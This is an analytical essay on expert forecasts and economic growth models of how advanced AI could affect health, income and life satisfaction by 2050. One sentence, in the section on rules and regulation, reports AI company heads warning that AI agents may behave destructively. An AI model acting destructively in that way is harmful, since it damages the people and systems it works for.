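The fourth round probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through conference and journal papers and those companies now publish fewer of them. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, a full sample would have given a date earlier than 2042. Company researchers know more about unreleased systems, but the fuller sample might not be more accurate, because they also have money and reputations invested in rapid progress.

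Another error arose in reporting the panel's answers. In its launch post for LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, which can be a very different number. If every expert were certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to read the descriptions generously and call it rapid, they would all answer 23% while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose "rapid". The same answer could come from experts who see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid. So the 23% can't be read as the probability of rapid progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the full report, prints the survey questions in an appendix that begins on page 94, so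 readers of the summary could easily have missed the problem. The AGI question of spring 2026 avoids this ambiguity because experts give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

Past accuracy would be the best test of these groups, but the RAND review points out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure it. The evidence so far is mixed. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. AI Impacts' respondents gave earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022 for 21 of 32 specific tasks, which suggests that the 2022 group had expected progress to be too slow. But when AI Impacts repeated 18 questions about specific tasks from 2016, respondents gave later dates for 15 of them, so the 2016 group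 may have been too optimistic about many of those tasks. All of this evidence concerns what AI can do, and there is hardly any record of how well these forecasters predict its effect on people's lives.

### Which estimates can be compared

The table lists the estimates with their conditions. Unless a row names another group, LEAP's figures are those of its experts.

| Question | Source and date | Answer | Condition | Comparable with |
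|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect is "extremely good" | AI Impacts: 2016, 2022 (559 answers), 2023 (2,704 answers) | medians 20%, 10%, 10% | HLMI exists | each other and Zhang and colleagues |
| The same | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (524 people) | median 20% | HLMI exists | the AI Impacts figures |
| Which of five worlds, by 2050 | Metaculus, November 2025 (245 people) | Singularia 19%, Futurama 30.6% | none | Manifold, but only for the categories, since its date is 2150 |
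| Size of AI's impact by 2040 | LEAP, spring 2026 | level 9: 24%; level 10: 11% | none | LEAP's answers of summer 2025, but no measure of benefit |
| Positive effect on the US over 20 years | LEAP, spring 2026 | 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters, 42.0% of the public | none | Pew's 2025 survey, roughly; these are shares of people |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | AI Impacts: 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | 2061, 2060, 2047, 2042 | science continues without major disruption | each other |
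| Year with a 50% chance that machines could do all occupations | AI Impacts: 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | 2136, 2164, 2116, 2098 | none | each other |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | LEAP, spring 2026 | 80% before 2100, about 40% by 2050 | none | HLMI dates, roughly |
| Median year for AGI | Metaculus: 2023, 2025 | 2039, 2031 | none | each other |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | probably in 2027 | no deliberate slowdown | the group's own earlier dates |
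| AI that can automate all white-collar work | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | no deliberate slowdown | LEAP's AGI, roughly |

The AI Impacts survey of 2023 is the best source for combining an outcome with a date, because the same researchers estimated both. They gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a median 10% chance of an "extremely good" outcome. Multiplying the two gives a 5% chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and eventually turns out extremely well. Using the 20% median from the 2016 and 2019 surveys instead gives 10%. As estimates of a flourishing outcome by 2050, these figures are too high in one respect, since much of the benefit would come later. They may be too low in others, because AI that falls short of HLMI could already do a great deal of good and newer forecasts give earlier dates for HLMI. The lower figure matches the 5% starting probability from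 the history of growth, but this is weak confirmation, since the historical figure covers only income and the survey never defined "extremely good".

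## What experts expect under slow and rapid AI progress

Two studies avoid the vagueness of "extremely good" by asking forecasters for numbers. The forecasters assumed that AI had reached a described level by the end of 2030, then predicted measures such as deaths, growth and life satisfaction, in some cases decades later. The first study is the tenth wave of LEAP, from the summer of 2026. The second, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), surveyed five groups about the US economy in 2030 and 2050.

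### The three scenarios

The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if running the system costs no more than the 2025 salary of a suitable professional for the same working time, and the results are about as dependable as a professional's.

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's; rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Automated laboratories with human assistants quickly improve solar cells or fusion-reactor parts | Years of research shrink to months or days; cancer cures made for individual patients |
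| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an experienced person a day | Almost all of those that take up to five days | Better than every human freelancer |
| Creative work | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Prize-winning novels, with the film version and the contracts |
| Office work | Well-defined errands of up to an hour | Projects lasting several days, with suppliers and budgets | Running a film studio as well as a very competent chief executive |
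| Driving | Better than in 2025, but not everywhere | Anywhere a person can drive on a road | Off-road too, and 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Home robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, faster, and fix the plumbing |

Even the slow scenario includes considerable progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the LEAP survey, puts the chance of reaching that scenario by the end of 2030 below one in a thousand, and notes that Metaculus users did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Bouchard's estimate seems far too low for software. By May 2026, METR had measured AI succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take people about three hours, and the slow scenario requires AI to complete only about half of day-long jobs. The estimate is easier to defend for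 robots. If software advances faster than robots, none of the three scenarios will fit well, and forecasters will have to decide which parts matter most.

The scenarios also stop in 2030. A forecaster asked about 2050 under slow progress can assume that AI reaches the rapid scenario's level in 2036, leaving the world 14 years to benefit. The gap between the slow and rapid forecasts for 2050 may therefore measure only the value of reaching that level earlier.

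Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that an expert panel at the end of 2030 would choose each scenario more often than the other two. On average, economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public 18.1%.

This wording is better than LEAP's original question about the share of panellists, but the answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. The blogger titotal gives an example in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a forecaster sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her answer should be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If an economist answers 14%, and also expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90%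 of the time but to choose "rapid" only 5% of the time when it isn't, he sees about an 11% chance of rapid progress.

### LEAP's forecasts of health, growth and satisfaction

If AI progress is slow, LEAP's median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050, about a third fewer than in 2023. If progress is rapid, the forecast is 500,000, or 80% fewer than in 2023. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths under rapid progress, but by a smaller margin. Preventing another 1.15 million deaths a year would matter enormously to the families concerned, but it would probably add less than a year to world life expectancy, because about 60 million people die each year from all causes.

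The median expert expects US life expectancy to rise from 79 years in 2023 to 85 in 2100 under slow AI progress and 95 under rapid progress. The rapid forecast adds 16 years in 77, only about a quarter more than the 13 years the United States gained in the 77 years before 2023. The slow forecast adds 6 years, less than half the earlier gain, which is plausible because few child deaths remain to prevent. Much of AI's contribution under rapid progress would therefore be to keep gains in life expectancy from slowing down.

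Some panellists thought these extra years would go mainly to people with high incomes. Optimists expected AI to reduce the main causes of death in ways that all Americans could afford. Others pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live much longer than Americans, so part of the gain would require no new medicine.

Under rapid progress, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The forecast for developing economies is close to 6%. They grew by 4.4% in 2025 and by nearly 6% a year in the 2000s, so experts expect rapid AI progress only to return them to the growth rate of their best recent decade. Some panellists argued that robots would let rich countries bring manufacturing home, which would prevent poorer countries from developing by moving workers from farms to factories, as earlier developing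 countries did. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts rich and poor countries by comparing the rapid-progress forecasts with past growth, but this doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because growth could also change for other reasons.

The panel also estimated how much Americans value AI, measured as the average payment adult chatbot users would require to give it up for a month. The median expert's figure is about $450 for 2026, and $1,500 for 2030 if progress is rapid. The 2030 figure equals $18,000 a year, about as much as people in a 2019 experiment required to give up search engines. These benefits are largely missing from GDP. But panellists noted that a minority of heavy users pull the averages up, so the averages are a poor guide to the typical user.

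Forecasts of life satisfaction barely depend on how fast AI progresses. Most medians for 2040 are close to the 2025 world average of 5.44 on the Cantril ladder, and no group's median exceeds 6.1 in any scenario. Forecasters noted that the 2008 financial crisis, Covid-19 and recent inflation had hardly moved the world score. Some added that the new wealth from AI would go to a few people, or that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose".

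### What economists expect for the United States

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. In the table, "AI experts" means the company and policy groups combined.

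| US measure | Latest figure | Economists, 2050, all things considered | Economists, 2050, rapid | AI experts, 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth (2045–2049) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 80% |
| Workers' share of business output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
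| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

In the rapid scenario, economists forecast large changes in the United States, but each figure they forecast has a precedent. US growth averaged 4.1% from 1951 to 1973. The richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939. Before the 1970s, far fewer women had paid jobs, and fewer than 60% of adults were in the labour force. No group's median forecast is close to the annual growth of about 30% that some economists have discussed.

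Economists forecast a surprisingly small rise in median household income under rapid AI progress. Their growth rates imply an economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% larger than they otherwise expect, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study. The economy would be about 2.3 times its current size, but median household income would rise by only 24%. Population growth explains a little of this gap. Some of it may also arise because forecasters extended each historical trend separately without checking that their forecasts were consistent with each other. Still, AI experts expect faster growth than economists do and a smaller gain for the median household.

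Economists also expect Americans to be slightly less satisfied with their lives in 2050 if AI progress is rapid (6.5 on the ladder) than if it is slow (6.7). The US score was 6.72 in 2024. Superforecasters gave 7.0 in every scenario.

### Where the disagreement lies

Karger and colleagues tested whether economists disagree mainly about AI or about economics. Variance is a measure of how spread out a set of possibilities is, and the researchers split it into two parts:

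total variance = average variance within a scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

They then divided each part into the uncertainty each economist expressed and the disagreement among economists. To do this, they fitted a curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, and compared the rapid scenario with the other two combined. The results for GDP growth in 2045–2049 are as follows.

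| Source of the spread | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a given scenario | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a given scenario | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Telling every economist today which scenario will happen would therefore remove only about 5% of the spread in their forecasts. For comparison, the researchers invented two forecasters who expect growth of 6% to 8% under rapid progress and about 2% otherwise. For this pair, the scenario accounts for 89% of the variance. The real economists' ranges for the different scenarios mostly overlap, and they disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham (2025), however, had earlier concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about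 the economics".

The result depends partly on how broad the scenarios are. Two economists may both assume rapid progress, but one may imagine excellent software and clumsy robots while the other imagines both working well. The calculation counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small because most of the written explanations that depart from the scenarios do so in the same way, by assuming faster software and slower robots.

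LEAP's forecasters agree less with one another. Across all the questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement among experts accounts for about half of the variation.

### How to use these numbers

How rich people will be in 2050 depends on growth in all the years before then, so the growth rate in 2050 is not enough to show it. The following table gives three growth paths that end at the rates LEAP's experts expect under rapid progress. Growth starts at 2% in advanced economies and 4.4% in developing ones, and the population of developing countries grows by 0.8% a year.

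| When growth reaches the forecast rate | Advanced economies: output in 2050 compared with 2026 | Developing economies: output per person |
|---|---|---|
| In 2030 | 2.9 times | 3.1 times |
| Gradually, by 2050 | 2.3 times | 2.8 times |
| In 2045 | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |

All three paths are consistent with the forecast, but output per person in developing countries triples by 2050 only on the first. The figure in Karger and colleagues' study is a little more informative because it is a five-year average, though those five years still come at the end of the period.

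Medians also leave out the extreme outcomes that matter most for flourishing. Under rapid progress, economists' typical 10th-to-90th percentile range for US growth in the late 2040s is 1.0% to 7.0%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions, the 90th percentile was 8.4%, because the pool includes the most optimistic economists' best cases. If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's median expert sees a 10% chance that growth in advanced economies will be at least 10% in 2050, and the same chance that it will be at least 11% in developing ones. If rapid progress has a 14% probability, the chance of reaching at least 10% growth in rich countries this way is about 1.4%. This estimate combines figures from two different samples and omits the chance of such growth under slower progress, which would add something to the total.

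The medians for separate measures don't necessarily describe the same world, because the experts who expect the fastest growth may not be those who expect the fewest deaths.

Two conditional forecasts can differ for reasons other than the effect of AI. In an invented example, there is a 25% chance of a great war, which would cut growth from 3% to 1% and make rapid AI progress impossible. In peacetime, the chance of rapid progress is 20%, and AI has no effect on growth. Average growth is then 3% with rapid progress and 2.4% without it. Comparing the two would wrongly attribute to AI a difference of 0.6 percentage points that is due to peace.

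Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote to their estimate of job losses. They subtract the 2050 participation rate under rapid progress (55.0%) from the rate under slow progress (59.2%). The 4.2-point difference equals about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million jobs lost to AI. They add that the two scenarios probably differ in other ways too. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the previous LEAP wave, says that its scenarios only "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress. The same caution applies to the added benefits of rapid progress.

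### Which levels the medians would meet

Level 1 of the flourishing definition requires median consumption of $28 a day and a world life expectancy of 82. Applying the growth paths in the table to today's median of $9.40 gives $24 to $30. This estimate is generous because a few large, fast-growing countries dominate the total for developing economies. Even if growth stayed at 4.4%, the same method would give a median of $22, far above the baseline of $14. Starting from the $14 baseline and adding only the acceleration gives $15 to $19. The income threshold is therefore met only towards the top of the more generous range.

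The life expectancy threshold is closer. If the ten-year gap between the US forecasts for 2100 grows steadily from zero in 2023, it will be about three and a half years by 2050. Adding this to the world baseline of 77 to 78 gives 80.5 to 81.5, just short of the threshold of 82. This assumes that the rest of the world gains as much from rapid AI as the United States does, which may be too optimistic for countries with weak health systems.

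Neither study forecasts the level 2 measures of poverty or child mortality. Growth of 6% in developing economies as a group could raise consumption near the bottom by the required 2.8 times, but only if the poorest countries kept up, and many have not. Reducing malaria deaths would save many young children, but malaria causes only about a tenth of deaths before age five, and the threshold requires all deaths before that age to fall by two-thirds.

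Level 3 looks least likely because it requires a ladder score of 6.0, and typical median forecasts for 2040 are about half a point lower even if AI progress is rapid. Only the group with the highest forecast might narrowly exceed 6.0.

If the median forecasts were right, the world would not reach even level 1 under rapid progress, although it would come close on health. When a median falls just short of a threshold, the chance of meeting that threshold is still not far below half. But level 1 requires meeting all the thresholds together, and in Karger and colleagues' study the rapid scenario was the least likely of the three.

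### Whether experts underestimate AI

Some evidence suggests that experts expect too little of AI systems. LEAP's median expert forecast a level on software tasks for the end of 2026 that was only slightly above what METR had already measured in May. Most forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also fall far short of AI company leaders' predictions, though those leaders have an interest in making bold claims. Progress could also exceed forecasts based on past trends if AI speeds up its own development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some experts believe this will lead to an explosion of AI capabilities.

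Economists would raise their growth forecasts only modestly if they thought rapid AI progress was more likely. They expect growth of 2.5% overall and 3.5% under rapid progress, which implies about 2.3% in the other scenarios if we treat medians as averages. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 60% would increase their overall forecast only to about 3%. Karger and colleagues compared their results with the LEAP panel's answers from February 2026 and found that the panel thought rapid progress more likely but made nearly the same economic forecasts. Many economists explained that factories, power plants and working habits take decades to change, and that ageing populations and trade wars would offset some of the gains.

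A more serious possibility is that economists have misjudged the rapid scenario itself. In that scenario, by 2030 machines can do most mental and physical work as reliably as people and at no greater cost. Yet the median economist expects that twenty years later unemployment would be 6% and growth would be slower than in the 1950s and 1960s. Regulation and slow adoption could produce that result, but they would have to hold back a very cheap technology for a very long time. Karger and colleagues concede that forecasters may have relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question.

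This criticism is a good reason to give very fast growth a higher probability than the economists did, and to put the probability of rapid AI progress above 14%. It is a weaker reason to change the forecast for life satisfaction, because the world score has stayed nearly flat while incomes rose and AI advanced.

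## How advanced AI could raise material welfare, and what could limit it

Growth models help explain why economists disagree about how very capable AI would affect the economy, because modelers must specify how AI raises output and what limits that effect. The income threshold requires the median person's consumption to triple by 2050, so AI must double what ordinary growth would provide.

### From cheaper tasks to faster growth

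A firm hands a task to AI when that costs less than paying someone to do it, and the same workers and machines can then produce more. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate the gain by multiplying four numbers:

gain in productivity ≈ labour's share of income × share of work AI can do × share of that work on which people use it × saving each time

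In one scenario for 2030, multiplying 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45 gives a gain of about 3%. The 0.4 is the share of suitable work on which people use AI, and the 0.45 is the saving in logarithms, equivalent to a 36% fall in the cost of a task. If people used AI on only 10% of the suitable work, the gain would be less than 1%, even with the same saving per task.

A gain like this happens once, so growth stays faster only if the extra output pays for more AI. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that anyone can run with their own assumptions, investment buys computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks, and output rises. Part of the new output then goes into more computing power and better software.

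The loop can also run through research, but new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a standard equation for this, in which ^ marks a power:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *I*^λ / *A*^φ

*A* is the level of technology and *I* is research effort. The number λ sets how much extra effort helps, and φ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. As *A* rises, the same effort yields a smaller percentage improvement, so steady progress requires ever more research. Output is

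*Y* = *A* × *K*^β

where *K* is everything that investment can add to, including machines that do people's work. Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

Suppose the economy doubles both its capital and its research effort. The extra capital multiplies output by 2^β, and the extra research eventually multiplies technology by 2^(λ/φ). If the two exponents add up to more than 1, output more than doubles, so the economy can increase capital and research by more in the next round, and growth speeds up. If they add up to less than 1, each round of growth is weaker than the one before.

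For the United States, λ/φ is about 0.32, and β is about 0.4 today because capital earns about 40% of income. Their sum is about 0.72, well short of 1. Investment cannot add people, but if machines could do everything people do, it could in effect add workers. β might then approach 1, which would bring the sum to about 1.3. At that value, doubling capital and research would multiply output by about 2.5.

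Higher research spending takes time to improve technology, which matters for a forecast with a date. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, research spending in 2030 is about a third higher than it would be without AI. That would raise the level of technology by 10% in the long run, but by only 0.6% by 2030. They call their estimate of this effect a probable lower bound, because better research does not lead to better AI in their model.

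Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a faster route that needs no new ideas. If AI workers are cheap enough, an economy can build more of them. At 2023 hardware prices, they put the cost of computing power equal to one human brain at about $15,000. The economy could grow by more than 30% a year if it invested about a fifth of its output, a normal rate for a rich country. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, which is within the range of expert estimates, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so eight years of progress would offset the tenfold increase. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

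### The tasks that stay scarce

In a hypothetical economy, each meal takes an hour of cooking and an hour of delivery. People work 100 hours in total, so they produce 50 meals. If machines take over all the cooking for free and the cooks become couriers, the same 100 hours of work double output to 100 meals. Further improvements in cooking cannot raise output any more. If the cooks do not switch to delivery, output stays at 50.

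Delivery has gone from half the cost of a meal to all of it. This is an extreme case of Baumol's cost disease: as some kinds of work become more productive, the rest account for a growing share of costs. A haircut takes a barber about as long as it did two generations ago, but he has to earn enough to keep him from leaving for a better-paid job, so haircuts become expensive compared with machine-made goods.

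Most real work is less rigid than the meals, because people can use more of whatever has become cheap. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, people need tasks in fixed proportions. When it is 0.5, a 10% fall in a task's relative price leads people to use about 5% more of it relative to other tasks. If σ is below 1, total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of the free tasks.

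Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a formula for what happens when a share *s* of all work, measured by its cost, becomes free and nothing else changes:

output is multiplied by [1 / (1 − *s*)]^[σ / (1 − σ)]

Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that the released workers and machines move to the remaining tasks, which changes the exponent to 1 / (1 − σ). The table applies both formulas to the case where half of all work becomes free.

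| Elasticity σ | Freed workers and machines stay idle | They move to the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no change | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |

So output at most doubles if people need the two halves in fixed proportions, but it can rise much more if they don't. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ, while Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that some estimates are above 1. The economist Charles Jones co-wrote both papers, which suggests that the evidence does little to settle the value of σ.

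Doubling income would require freeing 29% of all work if the elasticity is 0.5 and workers move easily to other jobs, but 80% if the elasticity is 0.3 and workers stay idle. Office, professional, managerial and sales jobs make up 62% of employment in the United States, but less in poorer countries, where many more people farm. Unless robots improve quickly, AI could not reach 80% anywhere, and even 29% might be hard to reach in much of the world.

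Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5. Making all cognitive work infinitely productive, which they count as a third of the economy, would raise output by 50% with the same elasticity, or by 18% with an elasticity of 0.3. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone with a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive, because she still has to decide what to calculate.

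History gives this idea some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of American businesses' productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, even if their existing machines had kept improving. The figure is shaky because they measured how many tasks firms automated each year by asking a ChatGPT research tool, a step they call "heroic". Other reasonable assumptions bring it down to 57%.

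Long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually take over every task. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that may need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, and helping a patient with dementia through a bad night. Growth explodes if machines take over everything, but if some tasks always need people, it eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. When Jones and Tonetti let automation continue at its historical pace, however, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years. A forecaster interested in 2050 can therefore focus on how fast machines take over tasks rather than whether they will eventually do them all.

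Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the gap between economists' growth forecasts and those of AI researchers. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

### Robots, energy, land, rules and demand

Robots matter most because physical work is the largest bottleneck that AI software does not remove. Korinek and colleagues leave out progress in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030. In their extreme scenario, wages in jobs that AI does not affect, such as construction, are 34% higher than they would be without AI because that work becomes the scarce part of production. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot and expect robot prices to fall as production increases.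 A robot that costs several years' wages in a poor country would spread slowly there even if it worked perfectly.

Energy and buildings limit how fast the loop can run. Data centres need power stations and grid connections, which often take longer to build than the data centres themselves. *GATE* includes costs for expanding too quickly, and limits on energy and on the heat that computers release into the environment. Korinek and colleagues test how much the speed of investment matters. In their extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32% above its level without AI. It would be 43% above if investors could supply any amount of capital at the usual return, and only 21% if capital were much harder to expand.

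Land is different because investment cannot make more of it. If land and other fixed resources earned 10% of income, β could be no higher than 0.9. The sum in the growth condition would still be about 1.2, so land alone would not prevent acceleration at first. But if people can't easily replace land with other things, its share of costs will rise as everything else becomes cheap, and β will fall. Housing near good jobs, for example, could become more expensive relative to other goods as society gets richer.

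Governments could restrict the training of large models, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or limit the data that companies may use. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to block explosive growth, because the rewards for not complying would be enormous. During the industrial revolution, they note, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and by the 1840s the government had given up. But Erdil and Besiroglu are considering the whole century. A ten-year delay makes little difference to a forecast for 2100, but it uses up more than 40% of the time left before 2050. Delay also looks more plausible than it did when they wrote. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for slower innovation because AI agents may behave destructively, according to udn's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*, a Taiwanese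 report on a survey of economists.

Demand could run short in two ways. First, people might have enough of what AI makes and prefer to buy other things from people. This limit seems weak for the world as a whole, since Erdil and Besiroglu note that raising everyone to the living standard of their own country's richest residents would multiply output many times over. Second, people who lose their jobs might stop spending, so firms would sell less and lay off more workers. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce such a slump, which is a serious gap in a scenario where 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

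### Why the models disagree

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity is Daron Acemoglu's, from 2024. According to Jones and Tonetti, he expected AI to raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. Aghion and Bunel replied the same year that different but reasonable data choices gave 0.7 points. Both estimates were made when AI systems could complete only much shorter tasks than they can now. Acemoglu's is still relevant, though, because the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues is only slightly above it.

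| Model | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Adds up cost savings on the tasks AI affects within ten years | Less than 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Same approach, other data choices | 0.7 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Machines keep improving at the pace of American business since 1950 | Growth reaches 2.5% by 2075 |
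| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry | Growth passes 6% by 2030 and explodes around 2060 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI does 4% of all work by 2030 | 2.4% growth in 2030, against 2% without AI |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | AI does 12% | 5.4% growth in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI does 30% | 15.4% growth in 2030 |
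| *GATE* | More computing power automates more tasks | Depends on the user's inputs; growth can accelerate |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can replace people in most or all tasks | About even odds of growth above 30% a year by 2100 |

In the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, moderate differences in assumptions lead to much larger differences in growth. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, the share of work that AI can do rises from 20% to 50%, the share of that work for which people use it rises from 20% to 60%, and the saving from each use rises from 0.30 to 0.80. Each input at most triples, but together they multiply the gain by 20.

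The scenarios come without probabilities. To compare the scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expect from AI and entered the answers into the model. The median result for 2030 was 5.3% growth, close to the substantial scenario. But about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks suited to it.

The paper's publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to Anthropic, which sells the AI system Claude and benefits when customers and investors expect AI to transform the economy. The paper's measure of which work AI already affects is based on how people use Claude. Readers can check its formulas, and it discusses mass unemployment at length, which is unlikely to attract customers. However, its values for 2030 are assumptions, and Anthropic's commercial interest means it is not the ideal organization to choose them.

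Even the extreme scenario does not guarantee a tripling by 2050. American output would be 40% higher at the start of 2030 than in mid-2026, but it would then have to grow by nearly 4% a year for another 20 years to triple. A tripling is easier to reach in Jones and Tonetti's fast case, in which annual growth rises to 13% by 2040, as Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports. On that path, income would be about two and a half to three times today's level by 2040. The blog's author expects automation to come earlier, and so expects growth of at least 30% by then.

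*GATE* overstates growth in two ways. Its standard version assumes an all-knowing planner who invests exactly the right amount in AI, which no real economy can do, and it ignores shortages of training data. It also understates growth by leaving out all productivity gains that do not come from AI. Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth by the end of the century, so their probability for 2050 must be lower. But if output grew 30% a year, it would triple in just over four years, so an explosion that began as late as 2045 could, in theory, still triple output by 2050.

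### What current productivity can reveal

Korinek and colleagues also estimate how much AI had raised American productivity by mid-2026. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers. Firms that use AI do so for only some of their work, so the researchers assume that people use it for 10% of the work it can affect, which makes up 14% of all work. Their formula gives a total gain of 0.25% to 0.4% since 2024. Productivity normally grows by that much in three to five months, so a boom, a recession or a routine revision of the statistics could easily hide the gain.

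The effects on the American labour market have also been fairly small so far, even though AI use has grown a lot. This does not favour the modest scenario, because all three scenarios start from the same 2026 figures and diverge mainly after 2027. Normal productivity growth in 2029 would be evidence against the two larger scenarios.

AI would have to reverse a worldwide decline in productivity growth. According to udn, this growth averaged 1.4% a year in the 2000s and 1.1% in the 2010s, and the World Bank expects about 0.8% this decade without a major technological change.

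The economist Chad Syverson told the Kent Clark Center that productivity statistics will probably understate true growth at first and overstate it later. A firm that spends a year retraining its staff and redesigning its work pays for that effort, but statisticians record little output from it. When the new system later raises output, the increase appears in the figures without the earlier investment that produced it.

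### Why GDP is not the same as living standards

GDP can miss gains that cost people nothing. Suppose a million people each pay $200 a year for help with their tax returns, and a free AI system takes over the work. GDP may dip and then recover as those people spend the $200 million on other things and the tax advisers find other jobs. GDP still leaves out the benefit to another four million people who could never afford an adviser and now get help for free.

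Much cheaper goods cause a similar problem. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so a product whose price falls towards zero soon has almost no effect on measured growth, however much of it people use. Measured growth then mostly reflects products that stay expensive, such as haircuts and housing. GDP could therefore understate how much AI benefits people who already have enough food and a decent home. It would understate the benefit much less for people who spend most of their income on food and housing, unless AI makes those cheaper too.

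GDP can also rise much faster than consumption. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, output has three uses:

output = consumption + investment + research

AI could require enormous investment. In the model, capital is worth about three and a half years of output, and in the extreme scenario the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. The extra machines and buildings would therefore cost about two years of output, and the economy would have to build them in roughly three and a half years. Over that time, AI would add little more than half a year of output if the 32% gain in output built up evenly, and it would add less in this scenario because most of the gain arrives late. Households would have to consume much less for a while, or foreigners would have to lend the difference.

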